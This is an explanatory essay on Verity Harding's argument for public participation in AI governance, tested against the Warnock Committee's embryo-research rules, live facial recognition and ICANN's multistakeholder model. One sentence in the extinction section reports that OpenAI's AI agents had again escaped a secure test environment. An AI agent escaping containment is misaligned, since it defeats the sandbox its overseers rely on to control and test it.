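# Verity Harding's case for public participation in AI

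## Who Verity Harding is and what she argues

Verity Harding (born 1984) is a British writer on technology policy who argues that people without technical training should help decide what artificial intelligence (AI) is for and where it may be used. She advised a deputy prime minister, ran public policy at the AI laboratory DeepMind, and now directs a research project on AI and international politics at the University of Cambridge. In her book *AI Needs You* (2024), she makes her case through three twentieth-century technologies: space flight, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the internet. She is defending public participation, which means that people who neither build AI nor hold office have a say in decisions about it, whether officials only ask for their views or they make the decision themselves.

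### From Westminster to DeepMind

Harding studied history, went into politics and became special adviser to Nick Clegg, Britain's deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015. In that job she worked on a contentious law to update the security services' powers for the digital age. *Who's responsible for AI?* (Marshall, 2024), a write-up of a podcast interview for the software company 1Password, quotes her recollection of a "huge deficit" in knowledge between technologists and the politicians who had to regulate them. She then joined Google, where she ran security policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Edward Snowden had just disclosed how much digital data American and British agencies were collecting, and her team spent much of its time explaining privacy and security to politicians.

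In April 2016 she became the first global head of policy at Google-owned DeepMind, a month after its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, as she recounts in her essay *Beware the Squirrel* (2023). Khalili (2026) writes in *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* that she stayed until 2020 and briefed leaders including Barack Obama and Emmanuel Macron. She also co-founded the company's ethics research unit and the Partnership on AI, a forum of companies, charities and academics. According to her University of Cambridge biography, she was a member of the OECD expert network that drafted the first intergovernmental AI principles. The biography also says she spent a decade at Google's parent company, though her own dates allow for only seven or eight years.

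At Cambridge, Harding directs the AI and Geopolitics Project, which the Bennett School of Public Policy set up to offer alternatives to an AI cold war or arms race. She also founded Formation Advisory, a consultancy on technology and society.

John Thornhill of the Financial Times, in a review that Princeton University Press quotes, called her "bilingual in politics and tech". Her book draws on that skill, and she also earns her living from it. If AI is a political matter, people who can explain it to politicians are worth hiring, and Harding's newsletter, which shares the book's title, offers subscribers the view of "a real expert". Hoopla's library listing for *AI Needs You* carries an endorsement from Clegg, by then president of global affairs at Meta. These connections are a reason to check whether the influence she describes belongs to citizens or to the advisers, officials and committee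 members she has worked among, though they don't count against her argument.

### The argument, step by step

In her own summary of the book, *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, Harding rejects the idea that inventions are neutral until people put them to good or bad use. She argues that politics and culture determine whose work gets funded, how the public receives the result and what rules apply to it. So there are choices to make about AI, including where to use it at all. She is happy for AI to recommend a television programme but much more nervous about an AI doctor or lawyer.

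Many of these choices depend on values. Good Reading's *AI Needs You* (2024), a magazine review of the book, opens with a 2022 case in which a New York concert venue turned away a woman who had come with her young daughter, because facial recognition had linked the woman to a lawsuit against the venue's owner. An engineer can measure how often such software picks the wrong face, but has no special standing to decide whether the owner of a concert hall may use it against people who are suing him.

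Harding concludes that in a democracy everyone may judge AI. In the interview that Marshall wrote up, she said a person's opinion is "no less or more valid based on the depth of their technological ...". When people stay out of the debate, she thinks it is partly because of "gate-keeping", by which she means a habit in the AI world of treating technical understanding as a requirement for taking part. Finally, she argues from history that societies can steer AI because they have steered powerful new technologies before.

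Two of these steps are claims of principle: that technical knowledge does not settle questions of value, and that citizens have a right to a say in how their society answers them. The others are claims of fact. Historians can check whether politics shaped earlier technologies and whether anyone steered them well, and a survey could find out whether gatekeeping keeps people quiet. Harding uses the history to show that trying to govern a technology is worthwhile, but citizens would be entitled to try even if every past attempt had failed.

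Harding writes that the influence of politics on AI "means we all have a role to play", but this follows only in part. Soviet politics shaped Soviet rocketry, yet ordinary citizens had no say in it. Politics can involve only a few ministers and their friends in industry. To conclude that everyone has a role, Harding also needs the democratic principle and institutions that make it effective.

The claim that opinions are equally valid also needs qualifying, because it applies to the value judgments in a question but not to the factual beliefs mixed in with them. If the software at the concert hall misreads some groups of faces far more often than others, someone who doesn't know this is judging a milder case. Harding allows for this when she says that people can educate themselves "to an extent", but much then depends on who does the educating and what they leave out.

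Harding's three historical successes show that steering a technology is possible, but they show little about how often it works, because she picked them. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a review essay, Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, discusses her book alongside Waqar Zaidi's history of attempts between 1920 and 1950 to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. The journal version of *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) recounts that both attempts failed, though more modest oversight of each came later. A reader who began with Zaidi's two cases would be much less hopeful about AI.

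### Three different requests

Harding asks for three things, and they give the public very different amounts of power.

Harding ends her summary with the line "AI needs you to have an opinion and to express it." An opinion decides nothing by itself, but it has an effect when somebody with power fears losing votes, customers or staff. Protests and elections are among the ways to create that fear.

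Harding wants institutions to consult the public. She writes that in her three histories, scientists and politicians "work together with the public". For IVF, they did this through the Warnock Committee, the British government inquiry of 1982 to 1984 into fertility treatment and embryo research. Consultation gives people a hearing, but the institution still chooses whom to hear, words the question and makes the decision. People outside the institution gain more influence only if a rule requires it to answer them or do what they recommend.

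Harding also wants elected leaders to set the direction of AI. One of the first lessons in her book is the need for "powerful political leadership to exert influence over the future direction of technology". This gives the power to decide to leaders rather than to the public. Voters can remove a government that handles AI badly, but they have only loose control over AI policy because the same vote also covers taxes, hospitals and everything else.

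None of Harding's three requests, as she makes them, would let citizens make the decision themselves. In its description of *AI Needs You*, Princeton University Press promises more than the requests would secure: "democratically determined values" and a society that takes the lead.

Harding's main example of leadership is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed first, and most other countries followed. They agreed that the exploration of space should be "the province of all mankind", that no state could claim the moon, and that nobody would put nuclear weapons in orbit. In Harding's account, Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson weighed national defence against the ideal of international cooperation, and reached an agreement with their chief enemy while nuclear war was a real danger.

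The treaty is good evidence that rivals can agree on limits, but poor evidence for public participation, because diplomats negotiated it at the United Nations and governments ratified it. Popular excitement about space may have made presidents care how their conduct looked, but that is much less than giving the public a part in the decisions.

In 1967 governments also owned the rockets that could reach orbit, so an agreement between governments bound nearly everyone able to break it. By contrast, Chesterman notes that companies released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University's AI Index counted for 2022. Governments that signed a treaty on AI would therefore have to make companies comply with it. Chesterman says Harding exaggerates when she calls AI "a blank sheet for global norms".

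### Chesterman's objections

Chesterman likes the book's attack on passivity and agrees that innovators should not settle the future alone. But he objects in *Silicon Sovereigns* that, for a call to ordinary citizens, the book has a strong thread of the "great man of history". The chapter on space centers on three presidents. The chapter on IVF focuses largely on Margaret Thatcher and Mary Warnock, the philosopher who chaired the committee, and Senator Al Gore is pivotal in the book's account of the early internet.

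Harding's book contains an answer to the charge that she forgot the citizens. She openly includes political leadership among her lessons, but she also calls the book a "love letter" to democratic policy-making, which she admits is slow and unglamorous. She praises the "normal people in meeting rooms" who built ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names and addresses. Her picture of democracy is coherent and fairly traditional, with leaders at the top, patient committee work in the middle and an attentive public around both. But it doesn't show what the citizens did, so the cases have to be examined one at a time.

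Chesterman's complaint about the "you" of the title is harder to answer. Harding begins after the Second World War, keeps mostly to the United States and Britain, and often addresses Western readers directly, as in "As leading AI democracies we must ask ourselves". In the introduction to his essay, Chesterman cites a United Nations count of prominent international efforts to govern AI, which found that seven rich countries were party to all of them and more than a hundred states to none. He does not connect the count with Harding's "you", but it shows how many people a Western "you" leaves out. Harding could reply that she is writing for people who can vote. "In a democracy, you do get to have a say", she told her interviewer, which bases the right to a say on citizenship. But AI products are used across borders. If an American system refuses a loan to someone in Lagos, that person has no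 vote in America, and Harding's argument as she states it gives them no claim to a say.

Chesterman also finds her examples "curious" ones for an argument about wider participation. Private interests now drive space exploration, with Elon Musk dominant in the American programme. Reproductive rights bitterly divide the United States. The open internet let in tools that "enhance surveillance" and "monetize human attention". This objection is weaker than it looks, because most of it concerns what became of each field decades later. Musk's dominance today is not evidence of who had a say in 1967. The objection does somewhat weaken her claim that the steering worked, since a settlement that gives way after thirty years is a smaller success than she suggests. Chesterman prefers the examples of public utilities, such as water and electricity, and limits on weapons of mass destruction. These show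 wide benefit and control, but they are hardly more participatory than hers.

### Extinction, then and now

Harding has long disliked talk of AI destroying humanity. In *Beware the Squirrel*, in May 2023, she wrote that she had thought "the fearmongers largely confined to the fringe" until ChatGPT gave them a new audience. She said of their story, "I just don't think that it's true." In April 2024 she called such conversations "very unhelpful", saying they obscured both the exciting possibilities of AI and more pressing concerns, including bias, accountability, security and safety.

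By the autumn of 2026 ministers and the heads of AI laboratories were discussing the subject. In August Fortune's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026) reported that a senior figure at Harding's old employer put the odds of human extinction at "not zero" but disagreed with Musk's prediction. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments on slowing down. Experts assessed these commitments in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Later that month Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded to warnings of an extinction-level event by urging countries to strengthen their defences (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). In the same week OpenAI said that its AI agents had again escaped a secure test environment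 and that it was pausing training for a second time.

Harding's 2024 advice about what to discuss has aged badly, even though warnings do not prove that extinction is likely. Governments now have decisions to make about loss of control, and a public that has learned to think of the subject as a distraction will have little to say about them. Part of her suspicion has held up better. She told Khalili in 2026 that the laboratories gain power by presenting AI as so new and powerful that "only we have the answer". Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) shares this worry but does not dismiss the danger. It argues that Anthropic's warning deserves to be taken seriously but should not be used to justify entrenching American laboratories.

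Harding's case for participation does not depend on her view of extinction. If anything, people have a stronger right to a say when everyone's life is at stake, since no one has agreed to bear that risk. Deciding how much danger to accept, and for what benefit, is as clearly a question of value as any she raises, though expertise matters a great deal in estimating the danger and judging whether a given safeguard will work.

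Harding takes confidence from history, but that confidence depends on her choice of comparisons. She rejects the atomic bomb and chooses technologies that left time for argument and correction. Britain took six years to get from the Warnock report to an Act of Parliament. If an AI system can do irreparable harm before a committee reports, these precedents are much less reassuring, and citizens would need a way to be heard in advance or to stop things while they think.

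### From citizens to countries

The September 2025 paperback of *AI Needs You* has a new foreword but presents the same thesis, according to Princeton University Press' *AI Needs You* (2025). Harding's emphasis has shifted, though. In an earlier interview, The Bookseller's *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI*, she said there was "some truth" to the story that AI is an arms race somebody must win. By June 2026 she was leading an anthology against that story, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). She still accepts that nations will compete, but she objects to the metaphor, which she calls "a self-fulfilling prophecy that fosters nationalism" in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She argues that leaders who believe in a finish line refuse to slow down or help anyone else, though nobody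 can say where the line is. She thinks the space race is a better comparison, and so still relies on the 1967 treaty as an example, as she did in the book.

The larger change is in which countries she expects to lead. Near the end of the book, she argued that the United States had another chance to lead, half a century after the treaty. In her June 2026 interview with Khalili, she blamed much of the tension between countries on American isolationism and called for a coalition of "middle powers", suggesting Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Britain. Each has something to bargain with, such as India's scale or Canada's minerals, and together they need not side with Washington or Beijing. Otherwise, she fears, the arms race will end in "excessive government control", with smaller countries as vassals.

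The proposal partly answers Chesterman's complaint about the Western "you", since three of the six countries are Asian. It does less for the reader the book's title addresses, because a coalition like this would give more governments a say over AI but leave each to decide whether to ask its citizens what they want.

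## The Warnock Committee: from public unease to a regulator

Harding thinks IVF is the closest to AI of the three histories in her book. Chesterman notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that Harding finds both debates share fears about corporate influence, an unknown future and what it means to be human. IVF is also her best case for public participation, because Britain went from alarm about test-tube babies to a working regulator, and members of the public had at least some part in that change.

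In IVF, a scientist fertilises an egg in a dish and a doctor places the embryo in the womb. In 1971 the physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe asked Britain's Medical Research Council to fund their work on IVF. The council refused, partly because it thought the ethics were uncertain. Edwards and Steptoe carried on, and in July 1978 Lesley Brown gave birth to the first IVF baby, Louise, in Oldham.

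Newspapers around the world celebrated, but Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, follows the historian Duncan Wilson in describing a public that grew critical after the first excitement. No country had a law on what scientists could do with embryos left over from treatment, and somebody had to decide. Anti-abortion groups saw a chance to reopen the Abortion Act of 1967.

### Sixteen members and a count of letters

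The government appointed the Warnock Committee in 1982. (Harding misdates the appointment in a 2024 interview with the training company DataCamp.) Its sixteen members met eighteen times between October 1982 and June 1984, and the House of Lords debated their report on 31 October 1984 (Hansard, 1984).

In BioNews' *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14 day rule*, Warnock said a scientist or doctor could not have chaired the committee because people who disapproved of embryo research thought they had no regard for morality and would not have trusted their findings. She thought a lawyer would have been "a bit suspect too". The committee did include doctors and lawyers, along with social workers, a theologian and one senior research biologist, Anne McLaren.

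Members spent about a year taking evidence. Nearly 300 organisations and individuals working in the field made submissions, 21 of them in person, and the public sent another 695 letters and submissions (Hammond-Browning, 2015, *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*).

The committee devoted its meeting on 9 November 1983 to the hardest question, whether to allow experiments on human embryos. In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, the Cambridge sociologist Sarah Franklin reconstructs the meeting from government files she found in a Lancashire repository in 2016. It began with a one-page count of the letters received so far. Eight correspondents supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected specifically to experiments on embryos. The members then spent the day discussing how such experiments might be controlled, and the committee's secretary wrote afterwards that it was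 their most constructive meeting yet.

### Why fourteen days

The committee later proposed the fourteen-day rule, which forbids keeping a human embryo for research more than fourteen days after fertilisation. The officials' briefing papers had offered several possible limits. An embryo in the womb begins to implant at five or six days and finishes at eleven or twelve, so either point could have been the limit. A Home Office inspector had suggested twenty days.

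McLaren gave the biological argument for a fourteen-day limit. A fertilised egg divides into a ball of cells, most of which form the placenta and the surrounding membranes. Only a small cluster develops into the fetus. At around two weeks, a line called the primitive streak appears in that cluster, and the cells begin to separate into the three layers from which the body's tissues grow. Until about then, one embryo can split into twins, or two can merge into one, so McLaren could say that there is not yet a definite individual before the streak appears. She said that if she had to name a stage at which "I began being me", it would be the appearance of the streak.

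Scientists who wanted more freedom and opponents who wanted no research at all both called the 14-day limit arbitrary. They could see no moral difference between an embryo of thirteen days and one of fifteen. The committee's own officials had conceded, in a paper before the November meeting, that any cut-off would be "somewhat arbitrary". In Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*, a critic adds that twinning is an odd reason for the rule, since no embryo in a research laboratory will ever become one person or two. He also finds that many people wrongly assume the primitive streak is the start of a nervous system, which develops later.

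Warnock replied that the public and Parliament needed a limit nobody could argue with. She told Franklin (2020), in *How the conversation around IVF has changed over 50 years*, that if the law had named a stage of development, another scientist could have proposed a more important stage or claimed that a particular embryo was developing late. A limit in days avoided these disputes. "Everybody can count up to 14," she told BioNews, "and everybody can keep a record."

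This is a good reason to set a fixed number of days, but it would support twelve or sixteen as well as fourteen. The biology gave the committee a reason to settle somewhere near two weeks, and it chose an exact day because the law had to be enforceable. Lawmakers set voting ages and speed limits in much the same way. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* recounts that an American government report had already proposed the same limit in 1979.

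### Parliament comes close to a ban

The Warnock report recommended requiring scientists to have a licence to handle human embryos and making unlicensed use a crime. It would have allowed licensed research on embryos up to fourteen days old, including embryos created for research. Seven of the sixteen members dissented on embryo research. Three opposed it outright, and the other four objected to creating embryos for it.

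The government invited comments until the end of 1984, and the comments were fierce. In the Commons on 23 November, one MP accused a Church of England group of "dodging the issue" by accepting research only on spare embryos, when fewer and fewer were spare (Hansard, 1984). But in February 1985, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban all experiments on IVF embryos. The bill failed only because backbench bills get little parliamentary time and its opponents used that time up.

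Five years later, in April 1990, MPs reversed the result, voting by 364 to 193 to allow the research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November. Hammond-Browning takes her explanation from the sociologist Michael Mulkay, who described the years between as a tug-of-war in which scientists agreed on a common position and campaigned for it, while their religious opponents were increasingly divided.

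The 1990 Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which began work in 1991. A clinic needs an HFEA licence to offer IVF, and a research team needs one for each project that uses embryos. The authority inspects the premises and can refuse or withdraw a licence. Keeping an embryo past the fourteenth day is a criminal offence. Under the Act, doctors and embryo researchers cannot serve as the authority's chair or deputy chair. Together with people who fund embryo research, they must hold fewer than half of the other seats.

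Harding regards the HFEA as a regulator in the public interest. The rule about seats is a strong reason to agree, because it prevents the professions the HFEA supervises from outvoting everyone else. Warnock believed the HFEA had "more or less ruled out rogue practitioners" in a trade whose customers are often desperate. But the lay members do not represent the public in the way an MP does, because ministers appoint them.

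### Was this participation?

The public participated in the Warnock Committee's work, if participation includes being consulted. Hundreds of people wrote in, and the government asked for views again after the report came out. The effect of the letters is much harder to determine. Hammond-Browning could not establish how the committee weighed its evidence, or be certain that members considered the public's submissions. Nobody published the evidence, and when she went back to the House of Commons Library in 2014, staff had mislaid most of what organisations had sent.

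The files that Franklin found show that officials counted the letters and put the count at the top of the agenda. A memo from October 1983 by Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, is more revealing. Warnock had told her staff in confidence that she personally saw no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage. But Croft thought Warnock recognised "the strength of public feeling", which meant there had to be controls and probably a cut-off point.

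Public opposition seems to have helped produce the limit on embryo research, although most of the people who wrote in about it wanted a ban. They influenced the committee because its members needed a result the country would accept, but the committee decided how far that influence went.

The committee can fairly be defended for not doing what the letters asked, because people who write to an inquiry choose themselves and the anti-abortion groups were well organised. Franklin says it was unclear in 1982 whether most British people supported embryo research. A panel of citizens chosen by lot would have given a better idea. Its members could have questioned McLaren and her opponents and then voted on the limit. They might well have chosen about fourteen days, but the decision would have been theirs, and the losing side would have had less reason to suspect that the chair had made up her mind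 beforehand.

The HFEA's later record is more encouraging. Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler, scholars of science and politics whom Franklin quotes, list the practices it went on to approve, including taking stem cells from surplus embryos and mitochondrial donation, which uses a donor's egg to prevent some inherited diseases. Each approval followed "extensive public consultation", and none caused the uproar or deadlock that similar debates did in Germany and the United States. Jasanoff and Metzler suggest that consultation may be why. It probably helped, but abortion divides American politics far more deeply than British politics, and consultation would not have changed that.

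### Did the limits help?

Harding also argues that the clear rules that followed the Warnock report encouraged investment and growth, contrary to the usual complaint that regulation kills innovation. Chesterman thinks she "over-eggs" the British law by calling it the most innovative and world-leading scientific regulation of the century.

The claim is weak for fertility treatment, since clinics evidently did not need a Warnock Committee to grow. IVF became a large business in the United States, which has no equivalent of the HFEA, only what Franklin calls a patchwork of state legislation. She describes rapid expansion under light regulation as the usual pattern around the world and Britain as the exception.

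The United States did, however, have some rules on embryo research. The board's 1979 proposal for a fourteen-day limit did not lead to a law. An expert panel supported the limit again in 1994, as *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* notes, but from 1996 Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos. The ban stopped scientists who depended on federal grants from doing this research, but in many states those with private money could do nearly anything. British scientists had one set of rules and could apply for public money.

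The vote of February 1985 is better evidence for Harding than any comparison with America. British embryo research was then heading for a ban, not a free market. Warnock said the fourteen-day limit was "the only reason" her committee's proposals got through Parliament. If she was right, the limit helped research by keeping it legal. This supports the claim that limits help a technology when the public would otherwise refuse it altogether, which is narrower than Harding's claim. A new limit may still be right for a product that a company can already sell freely, but there is no reason to expect it to raise sales.

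### Twelve years

The Act came twelve years after Louise Brown's birth. Harding argues that slow deliberation can produce better rules, though such a slow process may seem useless for AI when a company can put a model in front of millions of people within weeks. Baroness Hooper made the same case in a 2007 Lords speech that Hammond-Browning quotes, saying that preparing the 1990 law had taken almost ten years and "that was right and proper", because the law had lasted.

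The delay certainly changed the outcome, since Parliament would have passed Powell's bill if it had acted quickly. But that is an argument for delay only for people who prefer the 1990 law to a ban. Meanwhile, in 1985, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which inspected clinics and applied the fourteen-day limit until the HFEA took over. Anyone who wants AI regulation to follow the Warnock process's slow pace should also arrange interim oversight of this kind.

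The committee also had the advantage of setting its limit long before scientists could reach it, whereas AI regulators are mostly trying to set limits on products already in use. In 1984 nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for anything close to fourteen days. According to Cavaliere, the most anyone managed until 2016 was about seven, so the rule hardly restricted scientists for three decades. Then a British team and an American one grew embryos for twelve or thirteen days, and both stopped before the limit. The law required the British scientists to stop, and the Americans did so out of respect for what had become an international norm.

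Now that scientists can grow embryos to the 14-day limit, many want to extend it. Warnock opposed this. Cavaliere warns that the rule was a compromise between people who disagreed deeply, and that lifting it as soon as it becomes inconvenient would damage the trust it was meant to secure. In late 2024 the HFEA itself recommended extending the limit to 28 days. In *Regulate to Innovate*, Sarah Devaney (2026) described growing pressure to modernise the 1990 Act, from longer embryo culture and from embryo-like structures built from stem cells. She chairs a working group on the rule at the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body. Fourteen days was still the legal limit when she wrote in July 2026.

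### A Warnock inquiry for live facial recognition

Another reason Chesterman doubts the comparison with AI is that fertility treatment has an "unusually clear" goal, which is to help people have a child when they otherwise could not. That makes it easier to debate what goes beyond the goal and where to stop. AI has no single goal, so a Warnock Committee for AI as a whole would struggle to decide where to start, though a committee for a particular use of AI is easier to imagine.

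Harding's example is live facial recognition, in which cameras scan the faces of people passing by and software compares them with a watchlist. Warnock's reasoning about the chair would rule out a police officer or someone from the industry, because the people most worried about the technology would not believe the findings. The committee would need an engineer, in McLaren's role, to explain how the software fails and on whose faces. It would also need police officers who had used the system and people whom it had wrongly picked out. Warnock's sixteen-member committee had no real counterpart to that last group, because the embryos it was considering could not give evidence.

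Accuracy is probably the wrong place to draw the line, though it is the obvious one. An error rate depends on the lighting, the crowd, the watchlist and the software's threshold for a match, so experts would argue about it endlessly, just as Warnock feared they would argue about stages of development. A rule that an outsider can check would work better. Parliament might say, for instance, that police may search only for people wanted for a listed set of serious crimes, and must delete every other face at once. Someone with no technical training could read the watchlist and see whether officers had followed the rule.

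A body like the HFEA could enforce such a rule by licensing each user, inspecting the logs and prosecuting anyone who scanned crowds without permission. It would have a harder job than the HFEA, which supervises about a hundred clinics whose patients have asked for treatment. Cameras are far more widespread, and most of the people they scan have not agreed to it. Police want to find suspects and missing children, while shops want to keep out thieves. Many people would accept one of these uses and reject another, so the committee might have to set several limits.

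At the start of 2026, police in England and Wales had no Act of Parliament written for live facial recognition. They relied on their common-law powers and on data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had found that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because the force's rules left officers too free to decide whom to look for and where. From December 2025 to February 2026 the Home Office consulted the public on a dedicated legal framework, including a single body to oversee police use. In January, before the consultation closed, ministers announced that they would increase the number of police vans carrying the cameras from ten to fifty.

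The Home Office's proposals were about law enforcement. A British concert hall that wanted to turn away lawyers, as the New York venue turned away a mother in 2022, would still be governed by general data protection law.

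## ICANN: rules made by companies, engineers, governments and users

The HFEA gets its power from an Act of Parliament, so its authority ends at the British border. Harding's example of how to govern a technology that crosses borders is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit based in California. ICANN is a multistakeholder body, in which companies, engineers, governments and civil society groups make the rules together and none of them is formally in charge.

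ICANN coordinates the domain name system, which turns a name such as bbc.co.uk into the numerical address that computers use to find one another. A name has to lead to the same place wherever someone types it, so somebody must keep a single master list of endings, such as .com and .uk, and who runs each one. Whoever controls the list can decide who makes money from an ending, and could in principle disable every address under a country's ending.

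### From public network to private hands

Harding sees both bad and good in the history of the internet. American taxpayers paid for the early network, first through the Defense Department and then through the National Science Foundation, which ran a national backbone for universities and restricted commercial traffic. In the early 1990s the foundation let companies take over, and in 1995 it shut the backbone down. In Harding's account, a public asset passed into private hands, and the public that had paid for it was barely consulted.

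In 1998, a single company, Network Solutions, registered all .com names under a contract with the American government. The government wanted more competition and a less American system. It could have given the job to a United Nations agency, but it backed a new non-profit, ICANN, instead. The *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*, by the Carter Center, an American charity that monitors elections, calls ICANN a "noble experiment" somewhere between government and the private sector. It also says that officials consulted widely on the plan but never reached a consensus.

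Anyone may attend ICANN's meetings for free, in person or online, and speak at the public forum. At the March 2026 forum, a speaker called this kind of open dialogue "the bedrock" of the process (ICANN, 2026). Even so, someone whose employer pays for them to spend a week in Mumbai or another host city three times a year will have more influence than someone who joins online after work.

### Dubai, Snowden and the end of American oversight

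For its first eighteen years ICANN worked under a contract with the American government, which approved each change to the master list. Other governments resented this. At a United Nations telecommunications conference in Dubai in December 2012, Russia, China and several Arab states proposed giving governments more control over names and numbers. They withdrew the proposal, but the conference still passed a resolution that all governments should have an equal role in governing the internet. Eighty-nine countries signed the conference's treaty, while 55, including the United States and Britain, did not.

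Six months later, Snowden's disclosures made it much harder for Washington to present itself as the internet's neutral guardian. Harding believes the damage lasted. *Silicon Sovereigns* quotes her as writing that AI "is being built in an environment of shattered trust", between citizens and governments as well as between governments and companies.

In March 2014 the American government said it would give up its oversight of ICANN, on condition that no government or intergovernmental organisation took its place. This led to what Georgia Tech calls a "political firestorm" at home. Opponents said American oversight protected the internet from China, Russia and Iran. The Obama administration replied that an independent ICANN would be a better defence against countries that wanted governments to have more direct control. The argument lasted two years, and the oversight ended in October 2016.

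The strongest part of Harding's case is that the United States handed control of the internet's address system to ICANN, a body it did not run, and web addresses kept working. But the United States had strong reasons to do so, since refusing would have strengthened the governments that wanted to replace ICANN.

### How ICANN makes a rule

Suppose someone wants to change which personal details the buyer of a .com name must provide. The council responsible for general endings like .com can request a report and then vote to open a policy process. A working group of volunteers drafts recommendations, ICANN publishes them for anyone to comment on, and the group revises them. The council then votes on the final version and sends it to ICANN's board, which decides.

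Under draft bylaws from ICANN (2009), the companies that run the endings have three seats on that council, and the companies that sell names to the public have three. Commercial users and non-commercial groups have six each. A nominating committee fills the last three seats, one of which has no vote. If a large enough majority of the council backs a recommendation, the board can reject it only by a vote of more than two-thirds.

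Governments have their own 182-member committee, which can only advise the board and has no vote on it. When the committee agrees on advice without any formal objection, the board needs 60 per cent of its votes to reject it, and must then look for a solution that both sides can accept. The retailer Amazon's 2012 application to run the ending .amazon showed the limits of the committee's influence. Brazil and Peru objected because the name belongs to a region, the committee advised against the application, and the board rejected it. But Amazon appealed to an independent panel and won, and in 2019 the board let the company have the name.

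In its revised bylaws, ICANN (2016) replaced American oversight as a check on the board with the Empowered Community, which consists of the main groups that take part in ICANN, including those for governments and users. Together, these groups can block some of the board's decisions, remove directors or recall the whole board. An ordinary user can't do this alone and must first persuade the committee that represents users.

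### The election of 2000

ICANN once offered users a much larger role. Its founders planned a board of nineteen: nine directors chosen by individual internet users, nine chosen by technical and commercial groups, and the president. After a long argument, the board agreed to let users elect five directors in 2000, one for each region of the world. Anyone with an email address and a postal address could register for free.

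The organisers expected 5,000 to 10,000 members, but more than 158,000 people applied. ICANN (2000) reported that 76,502 of them completed registration, which required a code sent by post, and 34,035 voted.

| Region | Turnout | Votes cast | Registered members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 48.1% | 11,309 | 23,519 |
| Asia and the Pacific, with Australia | 46.2% | 17,745 | 38,397 |
| Africa | 40.5% | 130 | 321 |
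| Latin America and the Caribbean | 39.3% | 1,402 | 3,571 |
| North America | 32.3% | 3,449 | 10,694 |
| All regions | 44.5% | 34,035 | 76,502 |

Turnout was a respectable 44 per cent of people who had chosen to register, and the company that ran the vote said 13 to 18 per cent was usual for private elections. But Mondaq's *ICANN Committee Refines Governance Reform Proposal* put the number of internet users in 2002 at about 500 million, and even allowing for growth since the election, fewer than one user in 10,000 had voted. Because each region elected one director, one vote in Africa counted as much as 136 votes in Asia and the Pacific.

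The Carter Center judged the election largely open and competitive. It also found that ICANN's overloaded servers had kept an unknown number of people from registering, and that nobody could properly check the list of voters.

Voters chose at least two outsiders. North Americans elected Karl Auerbach, an engineer and persistent critic of ICANN, and Europeans elected Andy Mueller-Maguhn, a spokesman for the hacker group Chaos Computer Club.

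ICANN never repeated the election. In February 2002 its president, Stuart Lynn, called the idea of such elections "fatally flawed" in ICANN's *President's Report* (2002). He argued that governments had a better claim to represent the public than "a few thousands of self-selected voters", and proposed that governments nominate a third of the board. A month later, in Accra, the board voted fourteen to one, with two abstentions, for resolutions that rejected another global election for the time being. Directors were against it because they feared that an organised group could capture a vote among people whose identity ICANN could not verify, according to ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes 14 March 2002* (2002).

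Auerbach cast the only vote against and Mueller-Maguhn abstained, but the other three elected directors voted with the majority. One of them, Ivan Moura Campos, said that users needed effective ways to take part before they needed elections, and that voting without participation was "at best a smoke screen". Auerbach wanted one person, one vote. He called the remaining user programme "purely a fig leaf" in a message preserved by the mailing list Politech.

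The board had good reasons to distrust the election. The voters were self-selected, like the people who wrote to the Warnock Committee, and 130 of them chose a director for a continent. But ICANN could have tried to fix the election, for instance by checking identities better and giving people longer to register. Instead it reduced users' share of the board. A reform committee rejected Lynn's plan to let governments nominate some directors, but did not bring the elections back.

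According to ICANN, the user community now selects only one of the board's sixteen voting directors. The nominating committee, which includes some delegates from user groups, picks eight. These groups are local organisations, such as branches of the Internet Society, that belong to five regional bodies. Most internet users have never heard of them and have no vote.

### What Harding would borrow

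Harding suggests ICANN as a possible model for an international AI body, though she does not want ICANN itself to take charge of AI. In the new body, companies, technical experts, governments and civil society would write rules together in the open. Sue Halpern (2024), reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, quotes Harding's hope that such a body could settle "the kinds of rules of the road that AI will need to adhere to".

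Halpern thinks the fit is imperfect, especially because private companies own AI systems and the new body would lack a government's means of enforcement. Enforcement is the bigger problem, since private companies also run .com and sell the names under it, yet they follow ICANN's rules because they need a place on the master list. A company that sells names can lose the right to sell them if it breaks its contract. An AI company needs no such permission, so if an AI body ruled that every generated image must carry a label, a developer could refuse and go on selling its product.

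Enforcement is a harder problem than even Halpern suggests, because ICANN has needed governments too. Lynn wrote in 2002 that it had "no coercive tools", and that all its accomplishments had depended on government support, particularly from the United States. The US government had made clear that it would accept no change to the master list unless ICANN managed it. Governments could support an AI body in a similar way, for example by refusing to buy systems from companies that ignored its rules. But the body's power would then depend on how willing governments were to go without those systems.

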